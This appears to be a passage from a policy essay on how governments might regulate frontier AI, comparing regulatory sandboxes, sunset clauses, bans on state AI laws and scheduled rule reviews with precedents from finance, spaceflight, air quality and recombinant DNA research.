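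A case officer helps each company plan its test, which normally lasts about six months and involves a limited number of customers. Every company needs an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds other safeguards case by case. In one trial of automated financial advice, the company sent customers a report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This gave a qualified adviser time to check the advice, so customers had less risk of losing money.

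After the test, the company has three months to submit a final report, and it can apply to have the restrictions lifted. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives results for the first year. Of the 50 companies the agency accepted, 41 had run a test or were running one. About 90 per cent of the companies in the first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch. One company used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

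The last step should be to apply what the trial taught to the general rule, but the scheme is vague about how this happens. The FCA writes that it feeds what it learns into policymaking and supervision. But the process in its *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* ends with the company's report and its application for full permission. It does not require the agency to name the rule that a trial tested or decide whether to change it. The FCA also promises not to share information externally without the company's consent unless the law requires it, so outsiders cannot easily check what a trial found.

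### Money raised and companies that survived

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied whether joining the UK scheme helped companies raise money. The FCA picks promising companies, so a simple comparison with outsiders would be misleading. Because the FCA admitted companies in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, the researchers could instead compare those already admitted with those that would join later. They followed 56 companies from 2014 to mid-2019.

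Companies raised about 15 per cent more after joining the sandbox than those still waiting to join, a difference the researchers estimated at about $700,000 for an average deal. Their probability of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1 per cent. The researchers also matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar companies that never joined, and found almost the same effects.

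The size of the 15 per cent estimate depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or in millions of dollars. This is because companies raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs, since zero has no logarithm. The estimated change in the probability of raising money does not depend on the unit.

The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when most companies would still have been testing, so investors were probably responding more to the FCA's decision to admit a company than to the results of its test. Cornelli and colleagues interpret admission as a certificate of quality. That helps the company, but it would be a problem if customers of an AI product took admission to mean that somebody had found the product safe.

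The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that joining improved companies' survival rates and led to more patents. But Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found less benefit to companies in the same scheme. Participants did better than similar outsiders, but no better after joining than before, which suggests the FCA had picked stronger companies. The comparison of fundraising covered only 38 participants and 38 outsiders, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The paper also found that after one company joined, more start-ups entered its industry and raised more money.

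None of these outcomes measures safety. A company that sold people loans they could not afford might attract investors, survive and file patents. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed the first decade of evidence and found that researchers had measured how sandboxes affected the companies in them, but still had not measured the effect on the quality of regulation.

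### Whether sandboxes have changed the rules

In 2019, the World Bank and CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, asked 62 financial regulators about sandboxes and similar schemes and received 31 responses (CGAP and World Bank Group 2019). In early results, half of those who had replied said they had changed regulations in connection with sandbox tests "and similar initiatives". But CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, which also draws on public data about nearly 100 companies in 12 sandboxes, reports little evidence of formal changes. Both findings could be right if regulators mostly changed how they interpreted existing rules.

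It is also unclear whether the trials themselves caused the rules to change. Some policymakers told the World Bank that the changes came from open discussion between regulators and companies. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for that report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

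Doug Sarro's research on Canadian cryptocurrency platforms, which Allen describes, comes closest to a study of how a sandbox affects rules. Provincial regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. The temporary arrangements had in effect become permanent before the regulators learned what permanent arrangements should look like.

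None of this research traces a finding from a trial to an amended rule and then checks whether the new rule worked better, so the claim that sandboxes lead to better rules depends mostly on regulators' own accounts.

### Sandboxes for AI

| Scheme | What participants get | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Guidance, and no fines under the AI Act if they follow it in good faith | Every member state must have one, or share one, by August 2, 2027 |
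| Utah | An agreement that reduces penalties, for a year at first | Law in force since 2024 |
| Texas | Protection from punishment under waived state laws, for up to 36 months | Law in force since January 2026 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Particular regulations relaxed or switched off during a trial | Government proposal of October 2025 |
| US SANDBOX Act | Federal regulations waived or modified | Senate bill introduced in September 2025 |

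The EU's original deadline for national sandboxes was August 2026, but legislators postponed it along with the rules for high-risk systems. A country that opens its sandbox on the new deadline will do so only four months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin to apply. At the FCA's pace, a company that applied that day would finish testing around May 2028, five months after the rules began to apply. Spain moved faster, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025 and then publishing practical compliance guides. The 2026 law also created a sandbox run by the European Commission's AI Office, which will give priority to smaller companies, according to Cooley.

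The EU and Texas have a clearer route from trials to rules than the FCA does. National authorities in the EU must report each year on what they learned from their sandboxes, including any lessons for revising the AI Act, and must publish at least a summary. In Texas, the agency that runs the sandbox must send the legislature a yearly report recommending changes to the law. The UK government has asked for views on a faster way to make successful changes permanent. That would link trials more closely to general rules, but a small trial that went well could then lead to everyone losing a protection.

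A sandbox in Utah may already have informed a law. One of the state's first agreements was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025, Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human and limits what companies can do with users' data. But the law came only months after the agreement, so the wider research by the state's AI office probably contributed more than the trial.

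The SANDBOX Act would be the broadest of these schemes. AI companies could apply for waivers of federal regulations to test products or offer them temporarily, and a White House office would run the programme, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) report in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. Congress would receive regular reports, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). The bill offers most to companies that use AI in fields with detailed federal rules, such as medicine and aviation. Few federal regulations restrict a company training a frontier model, so it would have much less to ask for, and a sandbox that works by relaxing rules cannot be the first step in regulating it.

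The FCA also has a "Supercharged Sandbox" for AI, which received 132 applications and supported 23 companies, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. It provides data, software and computing power, so it is closer to a shared laboratory than to a live trial under relaxed rules.

### What a clean trial can rule out

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the health company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked on its own. Even if all 250 were correct, the system could still have an error rate of about 1.2 per cent.

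If the true error rate is *p* and the renewals are independent, the probability of *n* renewals without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, and any higher rate would make it lower still. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 renewals without an error, the rate could still be 1 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 renewals without an error.

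Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 incidents a day for a product that people used 10 million times a day. That might be acceptable if each incident were a rejected payment, but not if each were a death.

Real trials usually provide less evidence than the formula suggests. If 1,000 customers used a product daily for 180 days without an incident, the formula would count 180,000 uses and give a bound of 1 in 60,000. But if each customer did much the same thing every day, the trial would be closer to 1,000 independent tests, and the bound would be about 3 in 1,000. The formula also assumes that somebody notices every incident. If supervisors catch only half, they need twice as many uses without a detected incident for the same assurance.

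Enlarging the sandbox is a poor solution when the possible harm is severe, because the limit on customers that keeps *n* small also keeps the trial safe. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a trial with 300,000 uses would cause three incidents on average. Testers can find some failures in far fewer attempts by trying to provoke them in a laboratory, but they cannot infer from an unsuccessful search how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

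Other harms would not appear in a small trial however long it ran. An automated adviser that told 500 customers to sell the same shares on the same morning would have little effect on the market, but the same advice to 5 million customers could start a crash. Criminals may not look for weaknesses in a product until it has enough users to be worth attacking. And if a developer releases a model's weights, other people can remove safeguards that worked throughout the trial. Gans's argument that society learns about some harms only by deploying AI gives limited support to sandboxes, because the harms he has in mind often appear only when AI is deployed on a much larger scale.

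### What regulators can still learn

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that regulators also need to learn how to test and supervise, and that a few dozen trials can teach them a lot about both. In the first year of its sandbox, the FCA found that banks were refusing accounts to some of the participating companies, which prevented them from testing as planned. It also found that start-ups that wanted to test new kinds of insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. The first 50 companies were enough to reveal these obstacles, although 50 trials would be far too few to rule out a rare harm.

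A trial with an AI developer could show whether a planned reporting rule or shutdown power was workable before the government applied it to everyone. Officials could ask for a day's logs and see how long the company took to produce them. They could order the company, without warning, to shut down an AI agent, or give the same log to two inspectors and see whether they agreed that an incident had occurred. These tests would not show that the model was safe.

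Allen doubts that regulators need to relax any rules to learn such things, since they can talk to companies through an advice office. She also argues that sandboxes show regulators an unrepresentative set of companies, because those that already comply have no need to join and those that think the law does not apply to them stay away. An agency that has chosen a company may also start to want it to succeed, and become less willing to share bad news with other regulators. This is a particular concern for frontier AI, because so few companies build the models and those companies know much more about them than officials do.

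International trials have also proved difficult, which matters for models that companies release in many countries at once. Allen reports that when a network of financial regulators invited companies to test products across borders in 2020, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

A sandbox for frontier models could keep the close supervision without relaxing the rules. Companies would then have little reason to volunteer, so a government would probably have to make participation compulsory or offer another incentive, such as early guidance on what a future standard will require.

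## Expiry dates on rules and on bans on rules

In the invented example where an expiring rule did better than an entrenched one, the legislature dropped the rule as soon as it proved useless. Real legislatures sometimes renew a law without examining it, or let a useful one lapse because they cannot agree in time.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A learning period bars regulators from making safety rules until a set date, after which they are free to make them unless the legislature extends the ban. In both cases, whoever wants to prevent the change has to win a vote. With a sunset clause, that is the people who want the rule, and with a learning period, it is the companies that want to stay unregulated.

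### Laws made in a crisis

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), argues that laws written in ignorance should expire. Congress passes most major financial laws during or just after a crisis, when voters demand action and nobody yet knows what went wrong. Legislators then adopt ready-made proposals, many designed for other problems. These laws are hard to repeal because the House, the Senate and usually the president must all agree. For example, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from this requirement.

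Romano does not think more expertise would solve the problem. Central bankers negotiated the Basel rules on bank capital over many years, with little media pressure, yet the rules still encouraged banks around the world to hold the mortgage assets that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. She proposes that crisis laws expire after about five or six years unless Congress renews them, and that regulators be allowed to waive some requirements so that small experiments could show what works.

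John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, sees a different danger, which is that financial reforms weaken once the crisis behind them has passed. Investors are numerous and badly organised, while financial companies are rich and well organised. A crisis briefly allows a politician to rally investors and pass a reform, but the companies then regain their influence, and the reform weakens through timid enforcement and later amendments. According to Romano's account, Coffee expects the industry to capture any sunset review and thinks agencies usually correct a law's flaws without one. An expiry date would in effect give the industry a veto after the public had stopped paying attention.

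Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She adds that public hearings in Congress are harder for one group to dominate than an agency's technical rulemaking. These are fair points, but they do not remove the veto, because renewing a good law means overcoming the same obstacles as repealing a bad one.

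Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each approve 70 per cent of bills, independently of one another. A bill then has a 34 per cent chance of becoming law, so a bad permanent law has a 66 per cent chance of escaping repeal, and a good temporary law has the same chance of lapsing. If both mistakes do equal harm, and nobody tries to repeal good laws or renew bad ones, an expiry date is worth having only if the law is more likely than not to be bad. If losing a good law could allow a catastrophe, the probability that the law is bad would have to be well above 50 per cent.

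The American ban on certain assault weapons shows how a law can lapse despite wide support. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, and in 2004 a majority of senators voted for one. But the Senate then defeated the bill that contained the extension, the House never voted, and the ban ended that September.

Rules on catastrophic AI risk could be just as vulnerable. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic financial risk a "political orphan", because even investors' usual allies may oppose limits that could lead to job losses. Frontier developers are also few and rich, and the people they might harm are spread across the population.

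### What a second vote costs and what it adds

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen points out that expiry dates are an old and ordinary tool. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to publicly debate and vote on the need for an army.

A temporary law can take more or less effort overall than a permanent one. The legislature must pass a temporary law again to keep it in force, but Gersen argues that a permanent law also takes effort to keep, because its supporters must fight off attempts to repeal it. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to seek repeal in the second year when they can wait for it to expire in the third. The length of a temporary law also matters, because a ten-year law attracts much the same lobbying in its early years as a permanent one.

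When legislators vote on whether to renew a temporary law, they know more than they did when they passed it, and any panic that distorted the first vote has had time to fade. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as with newly recognised risks. But legislators may also pass a worse law because they examine it less carefully when it is temporary. Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

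### Whether expiry leads to a real review

American states have the longest record with expiry dates. In the late 1970s, 35 legislatures passed laws requiring government agencies to be reviewed or closed on a set date. By 1990 many states had lost enthusiasm because the reviews took so much time and money, though more than 20 still had some form of review when Romano wrote. According to the studies she cites, the early reviews were a success on balance. States closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. She accepts that this evidence is limited and mostly qualitative.

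The reviews also serve as a bargaining tool that helps a legislature reduce the governor's influence over agencies, according to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*. In Texas in 2017, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held back a bill to keep the state's medical board and four other licensing bodies open. He wanted to force a special session on unrelated matters, including which toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the agencies in that session, but the deadline did not improve the regulation of doctors.

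Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 of the Act let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. This power was due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it seven times by 2011, sometimes for only a few weeks. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the legal scholars Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, who presented the Act's expiry dates as a model because the dates made Congress reconsider its decisions in a calmer atmosphere.

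Many of the legislators who voted to renew Section 215 did not know that the National Security Agency had been using it since 2006 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public found out only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. A government oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States.

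The expiry date became useful once people had this information. When Section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, its defenders could not simply block reform, because they would have lost the whole section. Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection. In 2020, the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed. The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, but they had to learn what to bargain about from other sources. A frontier AI rule that expired without any reporting duty would leave legislators in the position Congress was in before 2013.

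Romano's own proposal is meant to prevent empty renewals. The original law would set criteria for its success, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more for credit. An independent panel with its own budget would collect the evidence and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the relevant committees did not act by a deadline, the panel's recommendation would go to a vote of the full House and Senate. This would make it much harder for legislators to avoid a decision, although they could still ignore the evidence when they voted.

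### Twenty years of learning about spaceflight

The longest test of a learning period has been in American commercial spaceflight. In 2004, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules to protect the people on board private spacecraft. Companies were building very different vehicles, and Congress feared that early rules would favour the wrong designs. The FAA kept its power to protect people on the ground. According to SpaceNews, it could also act after an event that killed or seriously injured someone, or that posed a high risk of doing so.

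The law relied on informed consent instead. A company had to tell passengers about the risks and its vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers then had to consent in writing and give up the right to sue the federal government. A 2007 Virginia law shielded companies from most claims by passengers who had consented, and several other states passed similar laws. In 2015, Congress added passengers to the system of waivers under which participants in a launch agree not to sue one another. The learning period had removed most safety standards and the waivers removed much of the threat of liability, so passengers had to rely mainly on disclosure.

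Congress originally set the ban to last eight years.

| Law | New end date for the ban |
|---|---|
| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, 2004 | December 2012 |
| FAA funding law, February 2012 | October 2015 |
| Short extension, September 2015 | Spring 2016 |
| Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, November 2015 | October 2023 |
| Several short extensions, 2023 and 2024 | May 2024 |
| FAA Reauthorization Act, May 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

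According to SpaceNews, the early extensions were granted because there had been too few flights to provide a basis for rules. No American company took a paying passenger to space on its own vehicle until July 2021. Congress had set the ban to expire after a number of years, but the knowledge it wanted depended on flights, so a ban that ended after, say, 50 passenger flights would have suited its purpose better.

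People did learn some things in the meantime. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one pilot and badly injuring the other. Investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked a movable part of the tail too early, and that the builder had not protected the design against such a mistake. The FAA also published recommended practices for companies to follow voluntarily. A year after the accident, Congress extended the ban by almost eight years, but this time it required the FAA to report on voluntary standards and identify measures of the industry's readiness for regulation. It also required an independent organisation to assess the industry's progress. The FAA's resulting report to Congress, FAA (2021), describes a gradual move from safety practices led by each company to ones led by the industry as a whole.

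The FAA hired the research organisation RAND for that assessment. The resulting study, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* by Ligor, Miller and colleagues, came out in 2023. Standards bodies had published 20 relevant standards by then, but the study found that companies had not clearly or consistently adopted them in a way that outsiders could check, according to Behind the Black's *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*. RAND still advised Congress to let the ban expire. It also recommended more money for the FAA and committees in which the agency and industry would work on future rules, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations Report Released by RAND*.

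The recommendation to end the learning period was reasonable even though the industry had made so little progress, because ending the ban would not itself have created any rules. The FAA would have needed several years to write them and could have kept learning during that time. If a legislature forbids drafting until an industry is ready for finished rules, the rules will come too late.

Flight records alone could not have settled the matter quickly. Koller and Nield (2020) put the fatal accident rate of human spaceflight at about 1 per cent, more than 10,000 times the rate for airlines. By the time of RAND's report, American companies had flown private passengers about ten times. Ten flights without a death are consistent with a fatal accident rate as high as 26 per cent. Regulators would have had to learn mostly from tests, designs and near misses. A government can require companies to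 report all three from the start.

Two of the RAND researchers, Ligor and Becker, later argued that passengers may not have enough information to judge the danger they are accepting. Congress disagreed with them about the ban and extended it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2024) still called commercial human spaceflight "a nascent industry", 20 years after the original law.

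The case for the ban is stronger than this history suggests, because space passengers are a small group of volunteers, most of them rich, and rules based on the vehicles of 2004 would probably have been poor. But that case depends on consent, and someone who dies in an attack planned with a frontier model's help never agreed to the risk. That person is more like someone living under the flight path, whom the FAA could protect throughout the ban.

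### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

In 2024, the policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed a similar learning period for AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states. Senators tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding more exceptions, but the compromise failed. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

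The bar would have produced almost no evidence about safety, because it did not require developers to report anything and assigned no agency to study what happened. It would also have blocked other sources of evidence. California passed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and the state probably could not have enforced the law's requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In 2035, Congress would have had to rely on whatever companies, journalists and researchers had chosen to make public.

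Ten years is also a very long time in this field. OpenAI did not exist ten years before the Senate vote. Even a shorter ban may last longer than its sponsors promise, since the companies it protects will ask for more time. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. It extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

### One rule or fifty

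The best argument for a national rule is that a company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere. It cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who have no vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and hostile states, and scientists who can safely test what a model knows about them, both of which a state office would struggle to match. Small developers would gain most from one set of rules to read.

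So far, the conflict between states' frontier laws is modest. New York largely copied California's law. A company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will usually meet California's too, except in emergencies, which California requires companies to report within 24 hours. Different rules become a serious problem when one state requires what another forbids, or when dozens of states each require a separate audit. A national law could prevent that, but only if it sets its own rules. The 2025 proposal would have blocked many state rules without setting any federal ones, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it.

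States mainly argue that they can try different approaches and learn from one another. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic version of this argument in 1932, describing a state as a laboratory that could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. This argument works well for laws on how people use AI. If Colorado makes employers explain automated rejections and Kansas does not, researchers can compare what happens to applicants in the two states.

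Comparing states works less well for rules on model training, because a developer that changes its model to satisfy California changes it for Kansas too, which leaves no difference to compare. States can still learn from one another over time. New York built on California's law and shortened the reporting deadline, and California is now considering independent tests after finding gaps in its own law. A national ban on state rules would stop that process unless the federal government took it over.

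A compromise is possible between one federal rule and fifty state rules. Under the Clean Air Act, California can seek permission to set stricter limits on car emissions than the federal government, and other states can adopt California's limits but cannot set their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. The arrangement still depends on federal politics, and in 2025 Congress revoked three of California's permissions.

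### A three-year bargain

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft for the U.S. House of Representatives dated June 2, 2026, proposed a narrower ban on rules, together with federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it later developed into the FRONTIER Act.

For three years, states would be barred from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Development would include training a model and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. States could still regulate how people use AI, apply their general laws and let victims sue under ordinary accident law. Courts would probably have to decide which laws regulate development. SB 53, for instance, requires a report when a company releases a model, and a judge might treat that as regulating either development or release.

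In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. All frontier developers above a lower revenue limit would have to report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The definition of an incident is broader than California's because it covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.

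The centre's legal authority, the reporting duties and the audits would also end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions the time limit on the bar but not those on the federal duties.

If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, its deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The bar on state laws begins |
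| Early March 2027 | Deadline to establish the centre |
| Early June 2027 | Latest date to appoint its director |
| End of June 2027 | Deadline to open a channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for safety frameworks, for hiring auditors and for the centre's first report to Congress |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the second report, probably the first with audit findings |
| January 1, 2030 | The bar, the centre's authority, the reporting duties and the audits all end |

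On this timetable, California could lose the power to enforce its rules on safety frameworks up to a year before the federal ones applied. A director appointed on the last permitted day would have about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and license the first auditors. Congress would have to negotiate a renewal during 2029, probably with only one annual report that covered any audits. It would have little more than a year's worth of evidence, though still much more than the ten-year bar would have produced.

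The draft contains part of what Romano recommends. Each year, the centre's director would have to tell Congress which definitions needed updating and which legal powers were missing. But the draft sets no test of whether the law has worked, creates no independent panel to apply one, and does not guarantee a vote. When a company shares information with the centre under the centre's general duties, the draft also forbids any government to use that information to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include running the audit system, so a company could argue that the ban covers its audit results. Congress could remove that doubt by stating that the ban does not apply to audits or incident reports.

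Having every provision expire on the same day would give both sides a reason to agree on a renewal. Developers would want to keep the bar on state laws, and safety advocates would want to keep the audits. But Congress might pass one short extension after another, as it did with spaceflight, or renew only the bar.

The common deadline would also make learning harder. Specialists may hesitate to join a centre that could lose its authority in three years, and a company that expects the audits to end has less reason to build good systems for them. If Congress let the whole package lapse, states could regulate development again, but the federal government would stop collecting reports just as states began to write new laws. State attorneys general could at least have asked for the incident and audit reports while the law was in force. A better arrangement would let the bar expire after three years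 and keep the reporting duties until Congress voted to end them.

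## Rules designed to be revised

A sunset clause makes a legislature choose between renewing a law and losing it. Adaptive rulemaking is gentler, because the rule stays in force and the legislature or agency decides in advance how to update it. For example, a food agency might limit a contaminant to 10 parts per billion and commit to reconsidering the limit every four years.

A regulator can review a rule on a schedule, or have discretion to change a duty whenever it sees a reason. A rule can also contain a trigger that changes a duty when a stated event occurs.

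| | Scheduled review | Trigger | Standing discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that goes in | Everything people have learned since the last review | A test result or event named in advance | Whatever reaches the regulator |
| Who decides | The agency, often with advice from outside scientists | Whoever judges that the event has happened | The regulator |
| What can change | Any part of the rule, including what it measures | Only the duty named in advance | Whatever the statute allows |
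| Where it stalls | The agency misses the deadline | People dispute whether the event has happened | The regulator hesitates |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is an idealised form of standing discretion, because their regulator reconsiders the cap in every period and never hesitates. Real regulators do, even when they can act at any time, as the FAA can by grounding a type of aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the type would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed its flight-control software. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people.

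### How often agencies look back

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that update their rules as knowledge improves. They found 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety. Only five qualified as planned adaptation, which required a programme to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and to gather new evidence for that purpose.

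More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier check of whether they had really happened and changed anything of substance. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In other cases, agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules. The highway safety agency that issued the truck brake standard published a series of reports on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

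The five successes covered air pollution limits, air accident investigation, drug safety and two sets of nutrition standards. The researchers found their cases through informal enquiries, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. Still, so few successes suggests that a promise to review a rule means little unless somebody can enforce that promise.

McCray and colleagues found that no agency was enthusiastic about building corrections into its own rules. Officials worried about enforcing a rule they might soon soften, about looking weak, and about the cost of reopening old decisions. The researchers also speculate that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing if an old argument reopens.

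In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to adopt them. The board has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. This system works without anyone predicting the cause of the next crash, because the investigators are ready before it happens. Frontier AI has no equivalent body, and developers mostly investigate their own incidents.

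### Air quality every five years

The Clean Air Act has the best-developed scheduled review. In 1977, Congress told the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend that the head of the agency change the limit.

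The limits on particles such as soot and dust show what the reviews can achieve.

| Year | EPA decision on particles |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Limits all suspended particles, including coarse dust |
| 1987 | Limits only particles up to 10 micrometres across |
| 1997 | Adds limits for particles up to 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | Cuts the daily limit for these fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
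| 2012 | Cuts the annual limit from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | Makes no change |
| 2024 | Reconsiders the 2020 decision and cuts the annual limit to 9 |

The statutory schedule required nine reviews by the end of 2020, but the EPA completed five. It finished the 1997 review under a court order after the American Lung Association sued. The EPA took even longer to revise its limit on lead, which it set in 1978 and did not change until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after another lawsuit and court order.

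The deadlines were still useful. Because they were set in a statute, outsiders could sue when the agency missed them, unlike with the six unkept promises in the survey. The schedule also created demand for research. McCray and colleagues point out that there is little reason to study a question the government has permanently settled. With reviews scheduled, Congress funded a ten-year programme of particle research to inform them.

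The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. The first rule targeted visible smoke, but later studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles. If the reviews could have changed only the limit, they would have produced a stricter limit on the wrong thing. The same problem could arise with compute thresholds if an agency can move the threshold but cannot replace computation with a better measure.

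Separating science from policy did not keep politics out of the process. In 2018, the EPA disbanded a panel of particle pollution experts that advised the outside committee, and in 2020 it left the limits unchanged. The next administration replaced the committee's members and then tightened the annual limit in 2024. In November 2025, after another change of president, the agency asked a federal court to strike down that limit.

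### Recombinant DNA

The most hopeful example of an early rule that could be revised comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody could estimate how likely this was, and Berg put off the experiment.

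In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, but scientists appear to have kept to it.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the suspected danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The meeting had obvious limits, since the scientists were setting terms for their own work and the organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda.

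The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued strict guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned some experiments. A laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH funding. Companies using their own money did not have to comply.

Scientists then tested the hazard. At a 1977 workshop, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be turned into an epidemic germ. NIH researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. The mice did not become infected, although a tiny dose of the virus itself would have infected them.

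The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. Congress had meanwhile considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into a statute, scientists would have needed another act of Congress to relax them.

Starting with a strict rule also gave the scientists who wanted fewer restrictions a reason to look for evidence, and they had the skills and laboratories to test the hazard. Under a lax rule, critics without those skills or laboratories would have had to prove the danger.

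Some biologists later regretted the episode, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The hazard they feared turned out to be small. But the mistake, if it was one, only delayed some experiments by a few years, and the NIH corrected it as the evidence came in.

| Condition in the 1970s | Does frontier AI share it? |
|---|---|
| At first, few laboratories could do the work | Mostly. Few companies train frontier models, but many people can modify a model once its weights are public |
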